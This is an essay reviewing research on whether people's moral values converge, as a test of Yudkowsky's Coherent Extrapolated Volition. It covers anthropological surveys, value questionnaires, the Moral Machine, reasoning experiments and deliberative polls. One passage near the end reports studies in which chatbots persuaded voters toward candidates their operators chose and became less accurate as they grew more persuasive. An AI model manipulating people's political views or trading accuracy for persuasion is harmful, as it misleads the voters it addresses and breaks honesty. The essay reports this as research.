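Yasawans prompted to think about intentions may judge accidents much as North Americans do, but this doesn't show whether people in different societies want the same things. To find out, researchers have searched anthropologists' reports for what each society calls good, and have given the same questionnaire to people in dozens of countries. They have found wide agreement about which things are good, but less about which matter most.

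### Seven things that almost nobody calls bad

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They took these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. For example, two rivals for a piece of land can avoid a fight by dividing it or by leaving it with whoever had it first. From these problems they derived seven kinds of behaviour that they expected every society to call good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. Donald Brown had listed some of these as universal, but Curry and colleagues note that his book contains no data and treat its claims as hypotheses.

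They used 60 societies that the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, had selected as a random sample of well-described societies from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year and knew the language. A search for passages about ethics produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of them noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant paragraphs, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. Of the resulting 962 observations, 961 presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admire a man for stealing openly because it shows that others don't intimidate him. Seven other paragraphs report that the Chuuk respect property.

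This is impressive, but the readers were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence that people approved of it, which made a positive result easy to get. The sample is also much smaller for some behaviours. The readers found praise for respecting property in 54 societies, but praise for dividing a disputed resource in only nine. If 28% of the world's societies disapproved of dividing things, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about one time in twenty. A random sample of 54 would miss them that often only if about 5% or fewer disapproved.

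In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They compiled word lists for each behaviour, such as "clan" and "cousinly" for family or "gallant" for bravery. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each value.

| Behaviour | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, word count | All 256, word count |
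|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Counting words measures moral values only roughly. The program picked out 579 paragraphs as expressing family values from a set that people had already read, but those readers had found such values in only 110 of the 579. The program also can't distinguish praise from blame, so a passage condemning loyalty to relatives would score as highly as one commending it. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that because the program behaves similarly in the old and new societies, the true figures are probably similar too. That is a fair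 inference about how often ethnographers mention these subjects, but it adds little evidence that nobody disapproves of the values.

The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative. The !Kung San do not value fighting, and their heroes are healers. Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and some Pashtun encourage children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. The researchers interpret such cases as conflicts between goods, such as courage and respect for property.

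### Which good comes first

Curry and colleagues had made a similar point in a footnote. They predict that a society will condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. This makes the theory harder to refute. It also narrows the finding to the claim that every society approves of these seven things when they do not conflict with anything it considers more important, and societies may differ about what is more important.

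Suppose everyone in two villages agrees that family loyalty and fairness are good, but the first village rates loyalty 9 out of 10 and fairness 8, while the second rates loyalty 8 and fairness 9. A man learns that his brother has stolen a neighbour's goat, and the elders ask him who did it. The first village puts loyalty first, so it expects him to keep quiet, and the second puts fairness first, so it expects him to name his brother. A researcher who counts endorsements will record complete agreement, and one who compares the ratings will find differences of only one point, even though the villages disagree about what the man should do. As with Ann's and Ben's weights, neither village is wrong about the facts. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 different orders, so sixty societies could share all seven and each rank them differently.

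Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies settled such conflicts, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before group, and others did the reverse. In some, people felt an overwhelming obligation to take revenge, while in others they put solidarity before revenge. A single society can be divided too. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of Montenegrin feuds in which the rest of the tribe badly wanted peace but deeply respected a clan that refused to sacrifice its honour to make peace.

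Several of the seven values also set people against one another even when they rank the values the same way. The instructions for helping one's group included siding with it in disputes, giving its members preferential treatment and going to war to defend it. Respecting property included not stealing "from your group at least". Two neighbouring peoples who both hold these values will each want their own side to win, like the two parents who both want the last dose of medicine.

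There is some evidence that people in different countries rank moral matters similarly when the matter is serious enough. In an older survey listed in the supplement by Curry and colleagues, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial offences. Respondents across the six countries broadly agreed about how much society should tolerate each offence, how much punishment it deserved and which offences were worse.

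### A common order of values

Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic values the twin studies used, asked people directly about their priorities with a questionnaire of 56 or 57 values, each briefly explained. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz groups most of the values into ten types.

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared value ratings from representative or nearly representative samples of adults in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54. In the adult samples, benevolence (care for the people close to one) ranked highest on average, followed by self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition came next, and power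 came last. A typical country's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the other countries, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the order by what groups need in order to survive. Families and villages need members who help one another, so parents teach benevolence early and often, and they discourage the pursuit of power because it damages relationships. The main exception fits this explanation fairly well. In all the black African samples, conformity came first and self-direction was unusually low. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people who grow up in households of more than ten need strict rules to get along. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and some of the African data were unreliable.

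Groups whose average ratings correlate at 0.9 can still disagree considerably. Teachers' and students' averages correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Students in the United States ranked universalism seventh out of ten, 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm. Singaporean teachers were 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on self-direction. Someone who wants an AI to reduce world poverty would find less support among the American students than one would expect from the overall correlation.

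Benevolence, which most samples rank first, is also a poor basis for a common plan. It concerns a person's own family and friends, so everyone can rate it 7 and have different people in mind. Universalism ranks high too, and it has the same object for everybody, as Hume's benevolence did. But Schwartz and Bardi remark that universalism may threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict with another group, which is when agreement is hardest to find.

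National averages also hide differences between people within a country. If half of each country put security first and half put freedom first, the countries would have identical averages despite the disagreement within each one. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries to measure patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to retaliate. They had checked their survey questions against people's behaviour in experiments. These preferences differed substantially between countries, but even more between people within a country.

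If more than half of the variance lies within countries, giving every country the same average would still leave more than 70% of the typical gap between two people, by the same square-root rule as for heritability. Having "grown up farther together" could narrow the gap further, since it might also remove differences of class and family. But people from the same country have already grown up together more than people from different countries have, and they still differ a lot in altruism.

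### Choosing whom a car should kill

On the Moral Machine website, people chose between goods instead of rating them. In each scenario, a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone, and the visitor decides who dies, for example two adults and a child in the car or three elderly people on the crossing. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the computer scientist Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed 40 million such decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

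Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. According to Sophos' *Self driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018), the Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was stronger in the Southern cluster than in the Eastern one.

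Here the clusters shared the same preferences but held them with different strengths, which can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose people in one country think that a child counts for as much as three old people, and people in another think one and a half. If they can save either one child or two old people, the first will save the child and the second the old people, although both say that they prefer to save children and to save more lives.

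MIT News reports that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made no marked difference to people's choices. This is consistent with the large differences that Falk and colleagues found within countries, because men and women can make the same choices on average even if men disagree widely among themselves. Inside Science points out that the participants were volunteers with internet access, not representative samples of their countries. The clusters are therefore better evidence about internet users than about whole populations.

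The more serious gap for CEV is that a click doesn't record how much the visitor cares. Someone who chose to spare the child after a moment's hesitation is recorded the same way as someone who would be outraged by any other answer, though Yudkowsky's rule gives the second person much more weight. Visitors also couldn't tell the researchers that they would be happy for another country's cars to follow a different rule.

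### Countries moving apart

Agreement might be increasing as people trade, travel and watch the same films. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) with data from the World Values Survey, which has asked many of the same questions since 1981. They analysed answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they put every country's average on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the averages spread in each round of the survey.

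The spread between countries' average answers widened for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The share of Australians who chose obedience fell from 39% when the country first took part to 18% in the latest round, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries, where people became more tolerant of individual choice, and Asian and African countries, where average answers hardly changed.

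Of the seven questions on which countries diverged most, only the one about obedience clearly concerns one of Curry's seven behaviours. The others were about homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on Curry's article, had objected that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead. When people are outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, it is not because he is a bad cooperator. If Bloom is right, a list of cooperative values can be universal because it leaves out the subjects on which societies disagree most.

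The divergence in values between countries has slowed, with most of it occurring in the first five rounds of the survey. Among 33 countries with data for each decade, values were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Countries in the same region have also become more alike. Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others. Jackson and Medvedev add that the 40 questions do not cover all values and that the survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

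People's genes cannot have changed much in forty years, so a difference in mental design did not cause the values of Australians and Pakistanis to diverge. This is compatible with the argument from shared design, which attributes such differences to beliefs and circumstances. But people with the same design can still respond differently to getting richer. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The two societies may be moving towards the same values at different speeds, or they may be changing in the same direction only for a while. Jackson and Medvedev lean towards the second interpretation, because wealthier countries had more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa.

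### Large overlaps and firm minorities

Differences between groups' averages can still be small compared with what the groups share. The psychologists Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead (2019) compared people of different countries, religions, ages, sexes, incomes and levels of education on measures such as values, moral attitudes and trust. On average, two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90%. If both groups' answers follow a bell curve, a 90% overlap means their averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, so most people would have trouble guessing a stranger's group from his answers.

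This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that foreigners have alien values, but groups can overlap even when the people within them disagree. Suppose that in each of two countries 60% of people would mildly like an AI to stop bullfighting, 30% don't care, and 10% think bullfighting is central to their way of life and strongly object. The two countries overlap completely, and their averages are identical. Yudkowsky used the same proportions in his example of a strong minority that might counter a mild majority. He gave no exact weights, but if a strong wish counted for more than six mild ones, the objectors would prevail.

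The published averages often don't show whether such a minority exists. Australia's latest average for whether divorce is justifiable was 0.74. That could mean that Australians all find divorce mostly justifiable, or that 74% find it always justifiable and 26% never do. In the second case, the 26% might object strongly to an AI that made divorce easier.

A small shift in the average can also change the size of a minority considerably. If two groups' views follow bell curves with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the curves overlap by 90%. But 2.3% of the lower group would lie more than two standard deviations above that group's average, compared with 4% of the higher group. The share of people with extreme views would therefore be about three quarters larger in the higher group, and these are the people whose opposition counts most under CEV.

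### What people endorse and what they would want an AI to do

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure volitions in Yudkowsky's sense. Schwartz asked people what guides their own lives, while CEV depends on what they would want done to the whole world. A teacher in Singapore may rate tradition highly for herself and have no wish to impose it on Canadians. If a Pakistani tells the World Values Survey that divorce is unjustifiable, we still don't know whether he would want an AI to prevent divorces in Australia. If he wouldn't, the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found leads to less conflict than it seems to.

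The agreement may be overstated in a similar way. Respect for property was the most widespread of Curry's seven values, but Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. An abolitionist and a slaveholder may both sincerely condemn theft, but the abolitionist considers slavery a form of theft. The survey would count both as endorsing property, even though their demands are incompatible.

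An endorsement also doesn't show whether the person would still hold the value under the extrapolation conditions. Someone may value obedience in children because he believes that disobedient children come to harm, in which case better information about children might change his mind, or he may value it for its own sake. He would tick the same box either way. The answers don't show the muddle and spread of a person's wishes either.

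The surveys suggest that present opinion can differ greatly from later opinion. Australians' average score for the justifiability of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between their first survey and their latest, within one lifetime. Some of the change came from younger people replacing older people who died, but a forecast based on the first survey would have put Australians on the wrong side of the question. CEV requires a forecast over a longer period, in which people would also learn much more than Australians did.

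## Whether knowledge and reflection bring people's values together

Step 4 of the argument from shared design claims that extrapolation removes the differences in people's values that come from false beliefs, poor reasoning and circumstances. No study can run the extrapolation, but researchers can imitate individual conditions of Yudkowsky's on a tiny scale by giving people some facts, questioning people who have thought about ethics for decades, or bringing strangers together for a weekend.

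Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, holds that disagreement among actual people is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree, because we cannot know what ideal reasoners would think. That seems too strong, because if small steps towards the extrapolation conditions regularly reduced disagreement, we would have some reason to expect larger steps to reduce it further. The reason would be weak, though, since the trend could reverse after the first few steps.

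### Whether people are judging the same act

The simplest way to approximate "knew more" is to ask whether people who disagree morally hold the same factual beliefs. In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that they usually don't. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* retells Duncker's example of lending at interest, which was a sin in biblical times and is now routine. Ancient borrowers were mostly in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest exploited them. Modern borrowers often use the money to make a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker concluded that the two periods had judged two different acts. The psychologist Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952.

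Boas and Brandt had said that some moral differences rest on differences of belief. Duncker went further and proposed that people who value an act differently always understand it differently. If true, this would strongly support step 4, but it is hard to test because one can nearly always find some difference in how two people understand an act. Ragsdale tried to test it by asking people to rank value words by importance and then explain them. One person who ranked equality first meant something very different by it than another who ranked it last. Ragsdale criticizes Schwartz's surveys for assuming that each word has a fixed meaning. But if meanings vary, some of the agreement in those surveys may be as illusory as the disagreement.

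Ragsdale applies Duncker's idea to abortion, which opponents condemn because they believe the fetus is fully human. Smyth replies that "person" and "human" are covertly moral words in such disputes. His example is Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot who wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. Peter addressed this remark to Jews, so he can hardly have thought they lacked human understanding. He denied them moral standing because they rejected Christ, and learning more biology would not have changed his mind.

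Smyth counts this as a purely moral disagreement, since Peter was right that Jews denied the divinity of Jesus. However, Peter also believed that Jesus was divine, and if that is false, an extrapolated Peter would know it. "Knew more" covers religious questions too, as it does for Yudkowsky's Bob. Knowing more may therefore remove more disagreement than Smyth's examples suggest, but only where the contempt followed from the religious belief.

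Smyth doubts that people's moral views usually rest on their factual beliefs. Someone who says that we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease probably just finds them disgusting, and would still want them dead if they turned out to be harmless. He suspects that few people who argue about whether the death penalty deters murder would change sides if they lost that argument. He draws on Haidt, who thinks that most moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. Smyth calculates that if 75% of moral beliefs arise this way, factual beliefs explain both sides of only about 6% of moral disagreements (0.25 × 0.25).

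The 75% is Smyth's illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation leaves out the 38% of disagreements in which facts explain one side's belief. Correcting that side could sometimes be enough to end the disagreement. Feelings also respond to facts, though slowly, and someone who had lived for years among harmless cockroaches might stop minding them. Still, Smyth makes a good case that refuting someone's stated reason will often not change their judgement.

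### Honour in the American South

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for a disagreement that would persist even with full knowledge, and chose one that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had found within the United States. Nisbett and Cohen thought that white southerners had inherited a "culture of honour" from herding peoples, among whom a man who let an insult pass invited others to steal his animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their experiments. In one, they wrote to employers across the country in the name of a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones, but when the applicant had instead stolen a car, region made no difference. In the other, an assistant bumped into students at the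 University of Michigan and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in insulted southerners and about 35% in insulted northerners.

Ignorance does not seem to explain the difference, because both groups know what an insult is and what the applicant did. Self-interest doesn't explain it either, since the southern employers were excusing a stranger. Doris and his co-authors allow that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how many deaths the code of honour causes. But southerners might also think the code is worth the deaths, and Doris and his co-authors put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that they would change their minds.

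Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that northerners and southerners disapprove of the same violence and differ only in how strongly. That may save the claim that they share a morality, but it helps CEV less, because people who care about the same things to different degrees can want opposite policies, as Ann and Ben do. Fraser and Hauser preferred the example of rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas, who judge causing a harm no worse than letting it happen, while nearby urban Maya and Western internet users judge causing it much worse. This difference would matter a great deal to people instructing a powerful AI, which could prevent almost any harm, but in some cases only by harming other people.

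The main reply to Doris and Plakias is that few of the people in these studies had tried to make their moral opinions consistent, and that their disagreement might disappear if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised March 2026) reports this reply but notes that philosophers haven't agreed on how people should do this, or on which influences count as distortions. Some think emotion distorts moral judgement, while others think we need it to judge well. The article considers confident estimates premature until they settle this. The designers of a CEV would face the same question when deciding whether a southerner who "thought better" would still be angry at an insult.

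### Reasoning skill and political facts

Even on questions of fact, more skill might not bring people together. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues found that the Americans who understood science best were the most divided along party lines over climate change and nuclear power. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) then tested why with 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Their experiment is the best-known imitation of the second extrapolation condition, "thought faster", which includes thinking better.

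Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of them got better, against 75% of those who used it, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers as counts of cities where crime rose or fell, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer favoured the ban for some people and counted against it for others.

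Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, people who scored higher on a test of numerical skill did better, and politics made no difference. On the handgun ban problem, participants whose politics fitted the correct answer found it more often than those whose politics didn't. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numerical skill and 45 among people with high skill. Kahan argues that an ordinary voter's opinion about guns has no effect on crime but may lose him his friends, so a skilled reader accepts a first impression that suits his side and works through the numbers only when it doesn't.

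Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that people read data in favour of their own side, but they did not find that skilled people do so more. Kahan complained to them that their sample was smaller and less varied than his, and *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces the exchange. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, found no sign of partisan reading on questions such as masks and vaccines.

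Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then answered Kahan's complaint in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They questioned a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand would be good enough, and covered five issues instead of one. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerical skill helped equally whether or not the correct answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less skilled half and 2 among the more skilled half, though that difference could be due to chance.

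The evidence is now against Kahan's claim that skill widens the divide, but it doesn't show that skill closes it. Good reasoners on both sides were more accurate, and across the five issues the gap between the sides stayed about the same. In 2013 Philip Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues reported that people became more moderate after trying to explain, step by step, how complex policies would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempts to repeat this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant.

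These experiments are a better guide to public debate than to CEV. An extrapolated voter would not need to work out from a table whether the ban reduces crime, because the extrapolation would supply the answer. But the experiments suggest that CEV's conditions should not be applied one at a time. If an AI first made people cleverer without changing their loyalties, some might use their new ability to defend what their friends believe.

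### Philosophers who have thought for decades

Professional philosophers are the closest we have to people who have thought longer, because they have training, time, and each other's arguments. They gave their views in the PhilPapers survey in 2009 and again in 2020, when 1,785 of the 7,685 invited completed it. These are some of the 2020 answers on ethical questions, counting everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it.

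| Question | Most common answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Pushing one man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible, 48% | Only other animal products are, 27%; neither is, 18% |
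| What ethics is fundamentally about | Character (virtue ethics), 37% | Duties (deontology), 32%; consequences, 31% |
| Whether they would choose immortality | Yes, 45% | No, 41% |

The strong majorities on abortion and execution might be the result of reflection, or they might come from who becomes a philosopher, since 67% of the respondents were atheists and 53% favoured socialism over capitalism. The divisions are easier to interpret, because philosophers know one another's arguments about duties and consequences as well as anyone does and still disagree. Views also changed little among people who answered both surveys. Most shifts over eleven years were under 2 percentage points, though the share who would not divert a trolley from five people onto one rose by about 6 points.

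A defender of convergence can reply that the survey selects questions philosophers still argue about and leaves out those they agree on, such as whether it is wrong to torture children for fun. The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit also argued that people have practised ethics without religious constraint for only a short time, and that convergence may yet come. Philosophers who disagree about the foundations of ethics also often want the same things done. One may want an AI to end malaria because of the lives it would save and another because we have a duty to the sick, but CEV requires only that they agree about ending malaria. The question about immortality is more worrying because it is directly about what people want for themselves, though an AI could still offer a longer life to those who want it.

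Thinking about ethics also seems to do little to make people better by their own standards, the third extrapolation condition. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some matters, such as eating meat, but they did not clearly behave better on any of the issues.

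### The order in which arguments arrive

In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgements are at least stable. They gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles, including the trolley cases, in varying order. People who first read about pushing a man to his death tended to judge diverting the trolley more harshly than people who read about diverting it first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

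A second study, in 2015, asked some participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case before they answered. This did not reduce the effect of order, and neither did being an expert on the question or already having a stable opinion about it. A philosopher might correct these questionnaire answers in a month of work. But since order can influence an expert's answers to two puzzles, the order in which people meet arguments over a lifetime might influence anyone's views.

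A small model shows how far this could go. Cara and Dan have identical dispositions, and neither has a view on whether parents may choose their children's genes. Both start at 0 on a scale where positive numbers mean "allow it" and negative numbers mean "forbid it". They will hear the same four arguments, two on each side. An argument moves a person 4 points if they are undecided or already lean its way, but only 2 if they lean the other way, because people examine unwelcome arguments more critically.

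| | First argument | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | For: +4 | Against: +2 | For: +6 | Against: +4 |
| Dan | Against: −4 | For: −2 | Against: −6 | For: −4 |

Cara and Dan have now heard all four arguments, and they disagree. The arguments can come in six different orders, and in all six the first argument determines the outcome. A second hearing widens the gap, moving Cara from +4 to +8 and Dan from −4 to −8. If they gave every argument its full weight, both would end at 0.

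If the question were purely factual, Cara and Dan would have made a mistake, because the order in which a person learns independent pieces of evidence should not affect the conclusion. With values this is less clear. Cara may look back and think she was right to be unimpressed by the objections. This sensitivity to order, called path dependence, would then be part of how she forms her values rather than an error for the extrapolation to remove.

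Suppose an AI applied Yudkowsky's measure of spread by extrapolating Cara many times, with the arguments in random order. It would find that she ends at +4 half the time and at −4 the other half, and it should conclude that she has no settled volition on the matter. The same would be true of Dan. So path dependence can prevent coherence even among people who share every gene and every starting value. Trying the steps in another order, as Yudkowsky suggests, might detect the problem but could not show which order was right.

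### A weekend with strangers

The condition "grown up farther together" is the hardest to imitate. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, has come closest with the deliberative poll. He and his colleagues survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a few days to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey.

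In the first national deliberative poll, in Britain in 1994, the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. When Texas electricity companies held such polls in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019 Fishkin's team gathered more than 500 American voters near Dallas. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

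These are large changes for a weekend, but most of them concern policies, about which people often have hasty opinions and mistaken guesses. A voter who stops supporting prison may want safety as much as before. The philosopher Christian List, with Fishkin and others, found that deliberation also brings people's rankings of the options closer to a single scale, such as from least to most public spending. People who share a scale agree on what the dispute is about, which makes a compromise easier to find, but they may still prefer opposite ends of the scale.

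The result also depends on who people talk with. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, discuss politics with one another, and did the same in conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more among themselves, and the two cities moved further apart on climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Fishkin avoids this by mixing his groups and giving them balanced briefing papers. Yudkowsky's condition puts all of humanity together, which should help, but it doesn't specify who talks to whom or who speaks first.

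In a study published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human moderator with an AI system called the Habermas Machine, which used a language model from 2022 that is now out of date. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticized that statement, and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

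People can accept a carefully worded statement and still want different laws, so eight points may overstate the change in what they want. Later experiments also showed that AI can move opinion in any direction its operators choose. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that chatbots shifted voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards whichever candidate the chatbots were instructed to support. In the same year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models, and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Agreement reached in conversation with an AI is therefore poor evidence of what people would want on reflection, unless the AI is truthful and does not favour any conclusion.

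In all these studies, people seem to converge most readily on what will work and least readily on how to weigh one good against another, as we would expect if knowledge mainly corrects instrumental values. But a weekend is very short compared with the life Yudkowsky had in mind, and afterwards the participants go home to friends who have not changed their minds. If Kahan is right that people defend their side's beliefs partly to keep their friends, then a humanity that had grown up together might have fewer sides to defend, and the same facts might persuade far more people. No experiment has combined these conditions. People who grew up together could equally divide into new camps, as citizens of one country do now.

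## 2010 to 2026: later positions on whether human volitions would cohere

Writers on CEV since 2010 have mostly argued from theory. Few have disputed that humans share a basic mental design. They have asked whether even one person's idealized wishes would be consistent, whether slight differences between people would stay slight once a very powerful AI acted on them, and whether people could bargain where they failed to agree.

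### Disagreement within one person

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and Chris Williamson considered extrapolating the volition of a single person. The idea resembles ideal-adviser theories, on which what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue. These theories appeal to advice because the informed version's own wishes may be of no use to you. For example, you may need to look up cinema times that the informed version already knows. Because of the resemblance, they asked whether the idea is open to the objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised against ideal advisers in 1994.

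Sobel pointed out that a person's outlook changes with age, so each person has many idealized versions, which may give conflicting advice. He also thought that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may spoil our judgement of another. An adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and remember them all at the end. The memories might poorly convey what each life had been like from the inside, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

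Muehlhauser and Williamson replied with a model inspired by Nick Bostrom's "parliament". The AI would simulate versions of the person that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade. No version would need amnesia, and the votes would settle conflicts between versions. The model did not resolve the objection about being better off dead. They also saw that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, most voters chosen at random would be insane. They thought an imperfect method could still be good enough, since CEV needs a good estimate of what somebody values, not a definition.

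Yudkowsky commented that conflicting voices had been on his list of problems since 2004, and he called the parliament the best model so far. He was less persuaded that we must live a life to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he didn't want that to count, in extrapolating his volition, as a reason to give it to him. He preferred to judge possible experiences by the person's current values. This avoids the heroin problem, but it also gives more influence to the values a person starts with, which differ between people.

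Shared psychology has no part in this dispute, which limits what shared psychology can explain. A woman has the same genes and childhood at twenty and at sixty, yet her idealized selves at those ages may disagree. One reader asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final way to settle conflicts between people. The question is fair, because a vote produces a decision even if nobody has changed their mind.

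### Everyday agreement and distant ideals

In September 2014 a LessWrong contributor suggested in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that coherence and extrapolation work against each other. The contributor gave the example of a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their beliefs hardly help predict whether they are polite or rude, but are a better guide to how they would vote or spend a fortune, and the best guide to how they would redesign the universe. The contributor thought that in almost every case one person's ideal universe would be hell for the others.

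Human minds may be close together on everyday questions but far apart on ultimate ones. The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" moves people towards their ultimate ideals, so the contributor concluded that more extrapolation makes coherence harder. This view accepts a shared human mind but limits its benefits to daily life. A reader doubted even those benefits, because social pressure quickly makes people behave alike without making them value the same things.

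The main reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, was that extrapolation would give a fundamentalist the AI's accurate expectations about what each choice would lead to, rather than just tell him that God does not exist and model his angry response. He would then be choosing between particular lives that people would actually live, where grand ideals have less influence. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not formulated this clearly in 2004 and was still unsure how to balance people's stated principles against their urges. The reply works well for people who have never pictured their utopia in detail, but less well for a monk who knows exactly what life in his monastery is like and wants everyone to live that way.

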